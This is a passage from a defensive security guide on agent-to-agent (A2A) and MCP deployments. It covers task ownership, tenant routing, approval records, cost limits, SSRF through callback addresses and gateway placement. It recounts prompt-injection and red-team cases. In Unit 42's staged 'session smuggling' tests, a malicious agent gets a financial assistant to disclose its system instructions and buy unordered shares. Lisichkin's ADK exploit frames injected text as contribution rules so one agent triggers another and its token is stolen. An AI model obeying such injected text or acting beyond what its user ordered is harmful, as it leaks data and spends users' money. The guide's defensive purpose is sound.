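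AgenticMail, a system in which agents assign each other tasks, treated task identifiers as secrets but exposed them to other agents. GitLab's *GHSA-hjwc-26pj-v3pm* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-57494. Any authenticated agent could look up another agent's name in a directory and list that agent's pending tasks with their identifiers, which were enough to claim the tasks, complete them or mark them as failed. Version 0.9.64 fixed the flaw. The advisory's score of 6.5 (medium) is calculated with no effect on data integrity, which is hard to reconcile with its own statement that an outsider could complete someone else's task.

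The server must also return "Task not found" both when a task doesn't exist and when it belongs to somebody else, so that callers can't find real identifiers by trial (enumeration). The A2A specification recommends this, but it also lists another user's task as an example for HTTP 403. The forwarder can reserve 403 for tokens that lack the scope a method needs, because that response is the same for every identifier.

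`CancelTask` and `SubscribeToTask` each return a distinct error for finished tasks. If the server checks a task's state before its owner, the rival learns from these errors that the task exists and has ended.

| Method | Correct answer for another firm's task | What can go wrong without the owner check, or if it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| `GetTask` | "Task not found" | The caller reads the quotation and the conversation |
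| `ListTasks` | A list and a total that both omit the task | The caller sees other partners' tasks, or how many there are |
| `CancelTask` | "Task not found", and the work continues | The caller stops the work, or learns that it has finished |
| `SubscribeToTask` | "Task not found", and no stream opens | The caller receives the current task and every later update |

An eavesdropper on `SubscribeToTask` would be hard to notice. The A2A specification allows several streams for one task and requires the server to send every event to all of them, so the task owner's stream would look normal. The methods that attach callback addresses to a task need the same ownership check as `SubscribeToTask`.

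### Messages that refer to someone else's work

The server must check the caller's access to every task named in a `SendMessage` request. A message with a `taskId` changes an existing task, so the caller must own that task. A message can also list related tasks in `referenceTaskIds`, which the agent is supposed to use to understand the request. The server has to check access to each of those tasks before it gives their contents to the model.

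The context identifier is easier to overlook. Suppose the rival sends a message with the manufacturer's `contextId` and no `taskId`. The server creates a new task that belongs to the rival, so a check on task ownership passes. But the A2A specification lets new tasks inherit earlier exchanges from their context, so the manufacturer's prices might be in the model's input when the freight agent answers the rival. The server should record who first used each context and reject anyone else who tries to use it before loading any history.

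The agent's tools can leak quotations too. Any tool the freight agent uses to search past quotations must apply the same owner filter. Otherwise, the rival could get the agent to reveal quotations that `GetTask` would not return.

### What ListTasks can leak

`ListTasks`, new in version 1.0, returns 50 tasks a page by default and up to 100 on request. Ghumare welcomes it because a client that lost its task identifiers previously lost the work as well. But if the server doesn't filter properly, the rival no longer needs to guess identifiers. If the forwarder stored 8,000 tasks, the rival could copy them all in 80 requests, including the prices if it set `includeArtifacts` to true.

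An owner filter applied too late leaks less than a missing one but is harder to spot. Suppose 300 of the 8,000 tasks belong to the rival, and the server fetches the newest 100 tasks from all partners before removing those the rival may not see. The rival gets about four tasks and a `totalSize` of 8,000. By adding filters for status and time, it could count how many quotations everyone else had requested in the past hour. The server should apply the owner filter before it counts, sorts and paginates the results. It should apply the filter again on every page, since a caller could alter a page token or use one issued to another partner.

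A Python library for MCP, the tool protocol, had no owner filter for tasks. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3481* (2026) explains that its default task handlers didn't record which session had created a task, so any client could list all tasks, read their results and cancel them. A client could also collect messages meant for another client, who then never received them. The flaw affected versions 1.23.0 to 1.27.1, but only on servers that had several clients and on which developers had switched on the experimental tasks feature. From version 1.27.2, clients can list only their own session's tasks and get "task not found" for others. However, if a developer explicitly chose a task's identifier, anyone who knows that identifier can still reach the task. OSV's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as 7.6 (high).

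MCP has since dropped its listing method. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks Extension* explains that many servers can't tie a task to a particular caller, which makes listing unsafe and leaves the task identifier as the only protection. MCP had also removed sessions, which could have limited the tasks each caller saw. An A2A server that authenticates every caller can tie tasks to their owners, so the forwarder can offer `ListTasks` to its partners. An A2A agent that accepts anonymous callers has no owner to filter by and should return an empty list.

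Dropping the listing method doesn't protect a task whose identifier has leaked. Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* reports that the proposal's requirement to check who is asking for a task is missing from the published text. A server can therefore follow the text and still give a task to anyone who holds its identifier. The extension requires callers to declare that they support tasks, but Mindgard points out that this doesn't prove a caller owns the task it asks for. If the forwarder also offered quotations through MCP, it would have to add the ownership check itself.

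### Why the tenant field is not an access check

A2A's `tenant` field only helps the server route a request and does not keep customers apart, despite its name. The A2A specification defines it as an opaque string with no set format, and the client copies its value from the Agent Card. If the forwarder ran a road agent and a sea agent at one address, the manufacturer and its rival would both send `road` to reach the road agent.

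Giving each partner its own value, such as `partner-17`, would not fix this, because the rival could send `partner-18` instead. The .NET library's guide tells developers to derive the tenant from the authenticated identity and never from a field in the request. The forwarder can still use `tenant` for routing, but it should look up which values each partner may use and reject any others.

### Authorization during a task

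When an agent needs permission partway through a task, its request may have to pass up a chain of agents. Suppose the manufacturer accepts a quotation, and the carrier wants a non-refundable deposit of €2,000 to hold a truck. The carrier's agent, which is working on a task from the freight agent, moves that task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains the deposit in a status message. The freight agent can't commit the manufacturer's money, so it moves its own task to the same state. The request then reaches the purchasing agent, which asks Anna for approval.

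The request can pass through every agent in the chain because it only describes what the carrier wants, but Anna's credential should go straight to the carrier's agent so that the other agents can't copy it. Anna can also refuse, or propose a smaller deposit, by having her agent send a message to the waiting task.

Once the carrier's agent has the credential, it may continue without another message. The agents above it should keep a stream open or poll the task; otherwise, they may not find out that work has resumed.

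The state shows only that an agent is waiting and doesn't authorize anything. If a server treated any reply to a waiting task as approval, the purchasing agent could authorize the deposit by writing "approved", perhaps because of injected text. AGNTCY quotes a passage from the working draft of the A2A specification that forbids agents from treating the change of state as authorization. The passage is not in version 1.0, but teams building on that version should follow it anyway.

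The same passage leaves open what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how someone can withdraw it. A2A messages also have no field that names the operation the caller wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. The carrier therefore needs its own precise record of what Anna approved:

```json
{
  "task": "c-52",
  "approver": "anna@manufacturer.example",
  "agent": "carrier-booking",
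  "action": "charge_deposit",
  "maximum": {"amount": 2000, "currency": "EUR"},
  "expires": "2026-10-07T10:15:00Z",
  "uses": 1
}
```

The code that charges the deposit compares the charge with this record and then marks the record as used. A charge of €2,500 or a second charge of €2,000 would need a new approval. Similarly, the draft text doesn't let an agent assume that a credential for one interruption covers later messages in the same task.

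AGNTCY proposes a standard token for such approvals, tied to the task, the agent and the permitted action, but does not issue it yet. Its existing software can require a person's approval before an agent uses a named tool. It checks the policy at each call, so a stricter rule can take effect immediately, before existing tokens expire. AGNTCY also suggests that callers declare the operation they want, provided that a declaration can only reduce what the caller may do. Otherwise, a caller could claim permissions it doesn't have.

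### Cost as a security limit

A partner that can read only its own tasks can still run up the forwarder's bill. Suppose its agent sends 10 messages a second and each causes 50,000 tokens of model use. (A token in this sense is a fragment of text, the unit by which model providers charge.) At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens:

```text
10 messages × 3,600 seconds × 50,000 tokens = 1.8 billion tokens an hour
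1,800 million tokens × $2 per million       = $3,600 an hour
```

Over a 60-hour weekend, this would come to $216,000. It could happen without an attacker, because a caller whose timeout is shorter than the task may keep resending the same message. The A2A specification allows servers to recognize duplicates by their `messageId` but doesn't require it. The forwarder should remember each partner's recent message identifiers and return the existing task for a repeat.

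Limiting the number of requests, the usual defense for a web service, works poorly for an agent because the cost of a request varies so much. At $2 per million tokens, 100 short questions of 2,000 tokens each cost $0.40. If each message instead includes a long document and sets off many tool calls, it might use 2 million tokens, and the 100 messages would cost $400. A request limit low enough to prevent the $400 bill would also block harmless use.

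### Deriving limits for one partner

The forwarder can start from the manufacturer's normal use. In its busiest hour, the purchasing agent requests 40 quotations with two messages each, and a message uses 20,000 tokens on average. That is 1.6 million tokens, or $3.20. Roughly tripling it for safety gives a spending limit of $10 an hour. The other limits follow in the same way:

| Limit for this partner | Value | Reasoning |
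|---|---|---|
| Tokens per message | 50,000 | 2.5 times the average; the agent's loop stops there |
| Spending | $10 an hour | About three times the busiest hour |
| New messages | 20 a minute | The partner sometimes requests 10 quotations at once, with two messages each |
| Tasks in progress | 10 | One burst of quotations, each taking about 30 seconds |
| Unfinished tasks, including waiting ones | 50 | 40 an hour, if the server ends tasks that wait longer than an hour, plus a margin |
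| Open streams | 20 | One for each task in progress, doubled to allow for reconnection |

The message limit alone would permit 1,200 messages an hour, which would cost $120 at 50,000 tokens each. The spending limit cuts this to $10. However, the server can't record a message's real cost until the work ends, so if 1,000 messages arrived together, all could start before it had recorded any spending, at a cost of up to $100. The server should therefore reserve the maximum of 10 cents before processing each message and return the unused part afterwards. The budget should also include paid rate lookups and fees for other agents, which aren't included in a token count.

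Streams use few tokens but hold connections and memory, so they need limits on both duration and number. Polling with `GetTask` is frequent but each request uses few resources, so it should have a separate, higher request limit.

All these counters have to be tied to the partner the token identifies, not to the token itself. Otherwise, a partner with five-minute tokens could reset its budget 12 times an hour and spend $120. If the forwarder offers several A2A bindings, they should share the counters.

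A partner that has used up its budget should still be able to read and cancel its tasks. The server should count a cancelled task as in progress until its model calls have stopped, because A2A doesn't guarantee that a cancellation succeeds. Otherwise a partner could get around the limit by repeatedly starting and cancelling tasks.

The forwarder also needs a limit across all partners, since a dozen partners with $10 an hour each could spend $120 an hour. The public chat page should have its own budget so that strangers can't use up the partners' share. But when a shared budget runs out, honest callers lose service too, so an employee should get a warning well before then.

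### Signs of failure and tests with two accounts

The log should record each request's partner, method, task, task owner, result and cost. It should distinguish a missing task from another partner's task, even though the caller gets the same answer for both. Log entries must not contain tokens or approval credentials.

To test the rules, the team can create two test partners, A and B, on a copy of the system that holds no real data, and give both valid tokens with the same scopes. B then creates three tasks: one in progress, one waiting for authorization and one finished.

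| Rule | Sign of failure in the logs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Callers read only their own tasks | A successful read or stream where caller and owner differ | A requests and subscribes to each of B's tasks. Every attempt should fail. |
| An identifier grants nothing | A caller changes a task or joins a context it doesn't own | A tries to cancel and continue B's tasks, refer to them, and start a task in B's context. B's tasks should not change, and none of B's text should reach A. |
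| Missing and forbidden tasks look the same | Many failed lookups by one caller, or errors that reveal the state of another firm's task | A requests B's tasks and some invented identifiers. The error codes, texts and typical response times should match. |
| Lists omit other partners' tasks | A `totalSize` larger than the caller's own number of tasks | A lists its tasks with each filter, then B adds a task. A's results and totals should stay the same. |
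| The tenant field grants nothing | A successful request with a tenant value not assigned to that partner | A sends B's tenant value. The server should refuse it. |
| Waiting for authorization permits nothing | A sensitive action without a matching, unused approval | A and then B reply "approved" to B's waiting task. Then B approves one action and asks for a costlier one. No unapproved action should go ahead. |
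| Each partner has its own limits | Spending above a limit, or a jump in new tasks or cancellations | A uses up its budget and gets a new token. The server should still refuse new work from A but let it read and cancel tasks, and B should notice no change. |

The team should run the tests through every binding it offers. It can't assume that a protocol's official test suite covers ownership. According to Mindgard, MCP's suite lists the ownership requirement but excludes it as untestable from network traffic. The forwarder's team can test ownership because it controls both accounts and knows which tasks belong to each.

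## Handling instructions, links and callback addresses sent by other agents

A partner can stay within its spending limit, read only its own tasks and still send text that misleads the freight agent's model. The partner's token identifies the firm whose agent sent a message, but not who wrote it.

### How hostile text arrives with a valid token

The partner itself may be dishonest. In April 2025, the security research team Trustwave SpiderLabs warned that a rogue A2A agent could attract every request by lying about its capabilities (The Hacker News, *Critical MCP and A2A Flaws*, 2025). Instructions hidden in an Agent Card can also mislead a caller's model. Even if the partner is honest, an attacker may have taken over its agent and keys.

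An honest, uncompromised agent can still pass on hostile text. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent copies a supplier's packing list into its request, and somebody has hidden in that list an instruction to include every customer's rate in the reply. The request would still arrive with the manufacturer's valid token over a properly encrypted connection.

Google's principles for agent security, which the developer Willison summarizes on his blog, require a system to reliably distinguish an authorized user's instructions from any other input. A language model can't do this by itself, so the program around it has to record where each piece of text came from and limit what the agent can do after reading it.

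### Limiting the agent while it handles a partner's text

A workable rule is to assume that a partner can use every tool available in a run that handles its text. Such a run should therefore have no tool that sends email, opens arbitrary web addresses or starts another agent with the forwarder's authority, even if the freight agent uses these tools for other work.

The restriction has to last as long as the text stays in the model's input. If the freight agent saves a summary of the conversation to long-term memory, an employee's run next week, which has far more powerful tools, may load it. The program should therefore store the partner's name with the summary and keep such summaries out of employees' runs.

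The forwarder can go further and separate reading from acting. A model without tools reads the message and returns only fixed fields:

```json
{
  "origin": "Rotterdam",
  "destination": "Milan",
  "pallets": 12,
  "weight_kg": 5400,
  "date": "2026-10-12"
}
```

Ordinary code checks that both cities are on the forwarder's list and that the numbers and date are plausible. The quoting step receives only these fields, not the original text. Injected text could still change the weight, but a dishonest partner could have given a false weight anyway. But the agent can no longer answer unusual questions, such as whether the truck can unload without a ramp, so an employee would have to handle those.

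### Agent session smuggling

Two agents may exchange many messages about one task, so a hostile agent doesn't have to succeed with its first message. In an attack that Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling, a malicious remote agent sends extra instructions between the client's request and the final answer. To demonstrate it, the researchers built a financial assistant that could retrieve a user's portfolio and buy shares. The assistant delegated research to a second, malicious agent.

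In the first demonstration, the user asked for the portfolio and then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with harmless-looking clarifying questions. Over several turns, the financial assistant disclosed its system instructions, its tools and their input formats, and its entire conversation with the user. The research assistant then delivered the briefing as expected.

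The second demonstration started with a similar news request. This time the research assistant sent back additional "processing" requirements, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user had not ordered. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew about the purchase tool, perhaps from the first attack. The developers' test interface showed the intermediate messages, but a typical chat page would have shown the user only the news summary.

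Unit 42 says its research reveals no vulnerability in A2A itself. The attack exploits an agent's trust in its peers, and any protocol that keeps a conversation going over several turns would allow it. This seems right, since A2A only delivered the messages. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use, and two staged scenarios are too few to estimate a success rate.

The victim in both scenarios was the client, so the forwarder runs this risk whenever its agent sends work to a carrier's agent. A calling partner can use the same method, because a task in the "input required" state accepts further messages. The freight agent should apply its tool limits to every turn. It can also cap the number of turns, since a quotation rarely needs more than three or four.

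### One agent's output as another agent's command

Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, but two flaws in Google's `google/adk-python` code repository show that such agents can still endanger each other. The repository contains the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), which developers use to build agents. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) describes how he found the flaws for the firm Pillar Security.

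The repository is on GitHub, where anyone can propose a code change (a pull request). A low-privilege agent sorted the pull requests. It had only three tools, which let it read, label and comment on them. More powerful agents reviewed code and followed instructions, but they started only when a trusted project member wrote a comment beginning with a particular mention.

The sorting agent commented from an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so its comments could also start the powerful agents. An attacker only had to open a pull request whose description led the sorting agent to write a comment that would start them. Lisichkin's first attempts failed because the agent ignored text unrelated to its instructions. He succeeded when he presented the comment as a routine step under the project's contribution rules. He tested this on a replica of the setup, but another researcher had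 already made Google's own agent repeat injected text.

The powerful agent's configuration didn't restrict its tools, so the attacker could make the agent run commands and steal its temporary token. The token couldn't change the code, but it could edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and approve changes in the name of the automated reviewer. The attacker could have forged a convincing review of a harmful change and waited for a maintainer to merge it.

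Google hardened the repository and credited Lisichkin, but paid no bounty for this report. It explained that a maintainer would still have to merge the harmful change, and that it doesn't reward reports of supply chain attacks that depend on social engineering (deceiving a person). This is a clear rule for a bounty program, but a weak reason to consider the design safe, because the forged review would have misled the maintainer, whose judgement was the last safeguard.

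Soon after Lisichkin's first discovery, Google added new workflows with the same weakness. An agent that analyzed public issue reports could post the comment that started a second agent, which wrote fixes. The second agent's shell tool accepted only two programs, but one of them could launch others, and nothing checked the files the agent wrote. Anyone who opened an issue could therefore have run commands on the machine and read a long-lived account token and a Google Cloud key.

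Google had removed the affected workflows by 2 July 2026 and confirmed the fix on 21 July. It considered the impact reduced because code goes through another internal import and review before reaching Google's codebase. Google had not decided on a bounty for this second report when Lisichkin published his account on 3 August.

In his article, Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production environment. In *I'll just call you*, his abstract for the DEF CON 34 security conference, he claims only "one of the first documented" paths of this kind towards a supply chain compromise.

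For an agent that forwards messages, the list of inbound interfaces should include any comment, ticket or email that can start another agent. Each agent should post from its own machine account, and the trigger for a more powerful agent should reject posts from those accounts. If one agent must start another, the second should receive no more authority than the person or partner who started the first had.

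### How a callback address leads into the private network

A callback address can do harm without misleading any model, because the server itself sends the push notifications. The purchasing agent registers a callback like this one:

```json
{
  "url": "https://hooks.manufacturer.example/a2a/t-7",
  "authentication": {
    "scheme": "Bearer",
    "credentials": "(a secret for this callback only)"
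  }
}
```

Another agent can register a callback address by calling `CreateTaskPushNotificationConfig` or by attaching the same settings to its first `SendMessage`, as Ghumare shows. If the receiving agent checks addresses in only one of these methods, unchecked addresses can still arrive through the other.

Server-side request forgery through this feature takes five steps:

1. An attacker who controls a partner's agent starts a task and registers a callback address that leads to a machine on the forwarder's private network.
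2. The forwarder's server stores the address with the task.
3. The task changes state, and the server posts an update to the address.
4. The firewall doesn't block the request because it comes from inside the network.
5. The internal machine acts on the request if it trusts everything on that network.

The attacker usually can't read the internal machine's response but can influence the request, because its body contains text from the task and the caller chose the credential in its header. If the server reports delivery errors to the caller, those errors may also reveal which internal addresses exist.

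Bishop Fox, a security firm, lists internal admin panels, programs on loopback and cloud metadata services as possible SSRF targets. A metadata service is an internal address from which a cloud machine fetches its settings, often including temporary credentials.

### Checks before each notification

The server should check the address when the caller registers it and again before every delivery, because the machine behind a name can change in between. This outline covers one delivery:

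```text
deliver(callback, update):
  url = parse(callback.url)
  require url.scheme = "https" and url.port = 443
  require url.host on the approved list for callback.partner
  addresses = look up url.host
  require every address to be public
  connect to one of these addresses
  check the server's certificate against url.host
  send update with the secret for this callback
  treat any redirect as a failed delivery
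```

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026) describes a tool that checked only that an address was well formed and began with `http` or `https`, then fetched it even if it pointed to a private machine or a metadata service. The forwarder can ask each partner for its callback hosts when the firms sign their contract. The server should compare the whole host name with that list, because an attacker can register a domain that contains the partner's name.

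**Resolved address.** An approved name can still lead to a private machine if an attacker changes the partner's records in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. The server therefore has to reject loopback, private and link-local addresses. Link-local addresses work only on the local network, and cloud metadata services often use one. The server should compare addresses in binary form because the same address can be written in several ways. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) describes a filter that blocked private addresses but missed loopback in one IPv6 notation.

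In a DNS rebinding attack, a domain name resolves to a public address during the check and to a private one moments later, when the program connects. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, therefore requires the check at connection time. The outline above meets this requirement by connecting to an address the program has just checked, without looking up the name again.

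A redirect is a response that tells the client to try another address, and many HTTP libraries follow it automatically. An approved host could therefore redirect the server to a private address. The proxy in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81091* (2026) accepted private addresses directly and didn't check redirects either. Notifications rarely need redirects, so the simplest policy is to refuse them all. If a partner does need one, the server must repeat every check on each new address.

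**Outbound traffic.** A mistake in any of this code could reopen the route, so Syed also recommends network restrictions that the operating system or container enforces independently. The forwarder can send notifications from a small separate process whose only access to the private network is to the queue where it collects updates. If the address filter fails to block a callback address on the private network, the process still can't reach anything there except the queue.

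The sending process should never attach the server's own credentials to a callback. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026) describes a flaw that let an outsider without a login name an address in a request header, to which the server then sent its own service account token. Grafana Labs rates the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10 and fixed it in version 0.17.1.

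Ghumare advises using a different token for each callback. If the forwarder used the same token for all of them, the manufacturer would know it and could send false notifications to its rival. The forwarder can't store these tokens only as hashes, as it can with API keys, because it has to send them. It should encrypt them and delete each one soon after its task ends.

### Checks on arrival

The manufacturer's callback address is also an inbound interface, and anyone who learns it could post a false quotation there. The receiver should first compare the secret in the notification with the one it issued for that callback. The comparison should take the same time whichever character is wrong, so that an attacker can't work out the secret from response times. The receiver should then confirm that the notification concerns the task it created the callback for.

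Repeated notifications are normal, because A2A requires the sender to attempt delivery at least once and allows duplicates. If the purchasing agent books a truck each time it learns that a quotation is complete, a duplicate could cause it to book two. The agent should record which results it has already acted on. Notifications can also arrive late, so an old "working" message must not reopen a finished task.

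A bearer secret doesn't protect the content of a notification. Somebody who copies a notification from a proxy's log can change the price and send it again with the same secret. The receiver can avoid this by treating each notification only as a sign that something has changed, and calling `GetTask` with its own credentials to read the real result from the forwarder. This adds one request per notification, which is worthwhile when the result commits money. The quotation is still another firm's text, so the purchasing agent needs its tool limits while reading it.

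### Links to files

If the manufacturer's message contains a link to a packing list, the freight agent has to fetch the file, so every check on callback addresses also applies to the link. A file link can do more damage than a callback because the agent reads the response and may repeat it to the caller. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65056* (2026) describes a web research tool that an attacker could steer to internal addresses through prompt injection. The tool then returned the contents, including credentials, to the model.

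The check has to be inside the function that fetches files, since the model may also find an address in a message or document. The fetcher should send no credentials of its own, stop after a set time and refuse files above a set size. It should pass the contents to the model as text from the partner, with the same tool limits.

A filter that blocks only private addresses doesn't stop data from leaving. Injected text can make an agent open a public web address that contains a customer's rate, which the site's owner can then read in the server log. An allowlist of hosts prevents this unless the attacker controls an approved host or can read its logs. The forwarder could also ask partners to put the file in the message, which A2A allows, so its own server doesn't have to fetch anything.

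### Protocol pivoting and the MCP Toolbox flaw

In October 2026 several organizations' fixes for SSRF drew attention to a broader idea called protocol pivoting. Its author is the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who signed the IETF draft as Syed. The draft describes an attack that moves through several agent protocols:

1. Hostile text enters content that an agent reads.
2. The agent uses an MCP tool against an internal service.
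3. It delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which trusts it.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service in the first agent's name.

Mohiuddin argued in May 2026 that the underlying mistake was structural and predicted that unrelated teams would make it. According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), by October Mohiuddin had reported server-side request forgery (SSRF) in the MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) of five organizations, and all five had fixed it. They were Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin says that five US federal MCP servers still have open findings.

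Google's case was the most serious of those with a published score. MCP Toolbox for Databases lets agents query databases and other services. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) explains that the Toolbox cleaned the values users supplied, but its HTTP client followed any redirect without checking the destination's address. An attacker could supply a path, directly or through injected text, that made the intended service answer with a redirect. The Toolbox would then send its request to an internal machine or any outside address. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Google scored it 8.0 out of 10.

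Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and protection against DNS rebinding. The Toolbox now also rejects an unsafe base address at startup rather than at the first request, according to the French summary *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*.

JPMorgan's documentation search server was vulnerable because only one of its two content-fetching tools compared the domain with an allowlist. The other fetched any address the caller supplied. A single shared fetch function would have applied the check to both tools. Weaviate's fix also uses an allowlist, which limits the addresses in its Google module's settings to Google's own hosts.

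The French summary also covers CVE-2026-97228, a flaw in software from the security company Rapid7. It scored only 2.7 out of 10, and Rapid7 fixed it in September. The gap between 2.7 and 8.0 is a reason not to treat all of Mohiuddin's findings as equally dangerous.

Five fixes by separate organizations are good evidence that the mistake recurs, but Mohiuddin was looking for it, so the fixes don't show how common it is. CloudTweaks (2026) reports that the security firm BlueRock scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers and found an SSRF exposure in 36.7% of them. That figure covers one pattern in one collection of servers, and BlueRock sells security products.

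The evidence for pivoting between protocols is weaker. NVD's entry and Stanciuc's account of the fixes describe servers that sent requests to unchecked addresses, which is only the second step of Mohiuddin's sequence. The French summary goes further and claims that in every case an attacker could make one agent pass malicious instructions to others. Mohiuddin's June draft calls movement across protocols an area for further analysis. The ADK flaws are a better-documented example of text from one agent triggering another, though the text travelled through GitHub comments.

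Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. He seems right about how the attack begins, and the flaws that companies fixed in response to Mohiuddin's reports are ordinary SSRF. The new name still helps designers because it draws attention to the handover between agents. If the freight agent passes a partner's request to an internal booking agent, the booking agent should apply that partner's permissions rather than trust the request just because a colleague's agent sent it.

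### What each defense fails to stop

Tool limits work even when the model has been completely misled, because it can't use a tool that the program doesn't offer. They fail when a permitted tool is enough for the attack. The sorting agent in Google's repository had only three tools, but the ability to comment was enough. Tool limits also don't stop an agent from disclosing information already in its conversation, as the financial assistant did.

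Human approval can stop a purchase or a change to the margins. Unit 42 recommends requesting it through a separate channel that the model can't influence, so that injected text can't rewrite the request. But people tire of approval requests. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, observe that users now "blanketly accept" tool runs. An approver may also rely on false evidence, such as the forged code review that Lisichkin constructed. The forwarder should therefore ask rarely, and show the exact amount and recipient.

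Content filters look for hostile text before the model acts on it. Unit 42 recommends them at runtime, alongside strict access controls on tools. It also proposes a "task anchor", a record of the user's original request. The client compares each later instruction with this record and ends the session if the topic drifts. This check might well catch an order to buy shares during a news briefing. It would be less likely to catch clarifying questions, or text like Lisichkin's that imitates the house rules.

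| Defense | Session smuggling | ADK repository | SSRF through a callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool limits | Prevent the share purchase if news tasks have no trading tool, but not the disclosure of the conversation | Limit what the second agent can do, but don't stop the first from starting it | No effect, because the server sends the request without the model |
| Human approval | Can stop the purchase, but comes too late for the disclosure | A maintainer must still merge the change, but may believe the forged review | Practical for approving a partner's hosts once, not for every notification |
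| Content filters | May notice the unrelated purchase, but could miss plausible questions | May miss text that follows the contribution rules | No effect unless something also checks the address |

The forwarder should put tool limits first, since they don't depend on anyone recognizing an attack. It can require human approval only for the few actions that commit money or change settings. A filter is most useful as an alarm, because if a partner's messages suddenly start triggering it, the partner may have an intruder in its systems without knowing it.

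## Placing the operator interface on the network

The forwarder can keep partners' messages away from the operator console entirely, because they only need to reach the freight agent. This is worth doing even if the console checks credentials correctly. An outsider could exploit the OpenClaw flaws in the bootstrap and plugin routes without a credential, as long as they had a network path to the gateway. If another such flaw appears, only people who can reach the console over the network can try to exploit it before the operator installs the fix.

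### Six placements, from least to most exposed

| Placement | Who can send the first packet | What then stands between that person and control |
|---|---|---|
| Loopback only | Any program or user on the gateway's own machine | The gateway's token or password |
| SSH tunnel | To the SSH server, anyone its firewall admits; to the gateway, only someone with an SSH login | The SSH key, then the token or password |
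| Private overlay network | Any device that the network's access rules admit | The token and device pairing, unless the network's sign-in replaces them |
| Identity-checking reverse proxy | To the proxy, often anyone on the internet; to the gateway, only the proxy | Employee sign-in, a list of permitted users and usually device pairing |
| Local network | Every device in the office, including a visitor's phone | The token or password, and device pairing |
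| Public internet | Anyone | The token or password, and device pairing |

**Loopback only.** Direct loopback connections skip pairing approval, so the token is the only barrier against a hostile program on the machine, and that program could be the agent's own shell tool. OpenClaw slows down a local program that presents wrong credentials but never locks it out, because a lockout could shut out the operator too. Web pages in a browser on that machine may also be able to reach loopback.

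**SSH tunnel.** SSH is the standard protocol for encrypted remote login, and it can also carry other connections. An employee might run this on a laptop:

```text
ssh -N -L 18789:127.0.0.1:18789 operator@gateway-host
```

The laptop then listens on its own port 18789, and SSH forwards whatever arrives there to the gateway's machine. OpenClaw's *Remote gateway setup* describes the same mapping for its Mac app. The gateway receives the connection from loopback, so it pairs the laptop automatically. An SSH login usually also gives its holder a shell on the machine, where the gateway's token may be readable in a file, so the operator should treat such a login as operator access.

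A **private overlay network** joins chosen devices through encrypted connections, as if they shared an office network. OpenClaw has built-in support for Tailscale, a commercial overlay service whose private networks are called tailnets. The gateway can listen on the machine's tailnet address, or it can stay on loopback while Tailscale's Serve feature forwards HTTPS requests to it. According to OpenClaw's *Tailscale*, a gateway set to listen on the tailnet address falls back to loopback if it finds no such address at startup, so the failure reduces access rather than widening it.

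A gateway behind a reverse proxy ranks as less exposed than one on the local network, even though a stranger can often load the proxy's sign-in page. This is because the stranger reaches only the proxy's code, while every device on an office network can reach the gateway's own code. This ranking depends on someone keeping the proxy patched. On a local network, plain HTTP also lets anyone who can observe the traffic copy the token. OpenClaw refuses to start on anything wider than loopback without authentication, and advises operators who need a local network to admit only a short list of source addresses.

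**Public internet.** Tailscale's Funnel feature publishes the gateway at a public address, and OpenClaw won't start it without a password. A random token of 64 hexadecimal characters is practically impossible to guess, so the danger comes from leaked tokens and flaws that bypass the password or token check, and attackers look for both. In *Caught in the Wild*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) ran a decoy gateway on port 18789 for Pillar Security, and the first probes arrived within minutes.

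### How a reverse proxy made strangers look local

In January 2026, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly reported that outsiders could open other people's consoles. AppSec Adventures' *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026) summarizes his report of the same name. Visitors to the exposed consoles could access credentials and conversation histories and run commands with the owner's authority. O'Reilly found that protection varied, and eight of the gateways he examined by hand had no authentication, according to a quotation in *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026).

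AppSec Adventures attributes the exposure to misconfiguration and to defaults left over from development. The defaults deserve much of the blame because two of them interacted badly. A gateway without a token or password accepted everyone, and a gateway behind a proxy on the same machine treated every user as local, even though many operators add a proxy to improve security.

A code change by orlyjamie and Steinberger, *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, fixed the proxy error. Fogel and Cohen date the fix to 26 January 2026 and credit O'Reilly with reporting the error. On the same day, the project stopped treating a missing token as permission to connect.

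Before the code change, a gateway with a token probably still required it for proxied connections, but then paired the stranger's device without approval. Fogel and Cohen write that these connections bypassed authentication entirely, but the code change supports a narrower reading. It adds an outright refusal only for gateways with authentication switched off, and otherwise just stops treating the connections as local.

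### One request under the old and new rules

Suppose a stranger at 203.0.113.9 opens the public address of a gateway with no token. A proxy on the same machine accepts the connection. It opens a second one from 127.0.0.1 to the gateway, and adds the header `X-Forwarded-For: 203.0.113.9`. Under the old rule, the gateway handled the request like this:

1. It read the source address of the connection, 127.0.0.1.
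2. It ignored the header, because the operator had not listed the proxy in the `gateway.trustedProxies` setting.
3. It concluded that the client was on the same machine.
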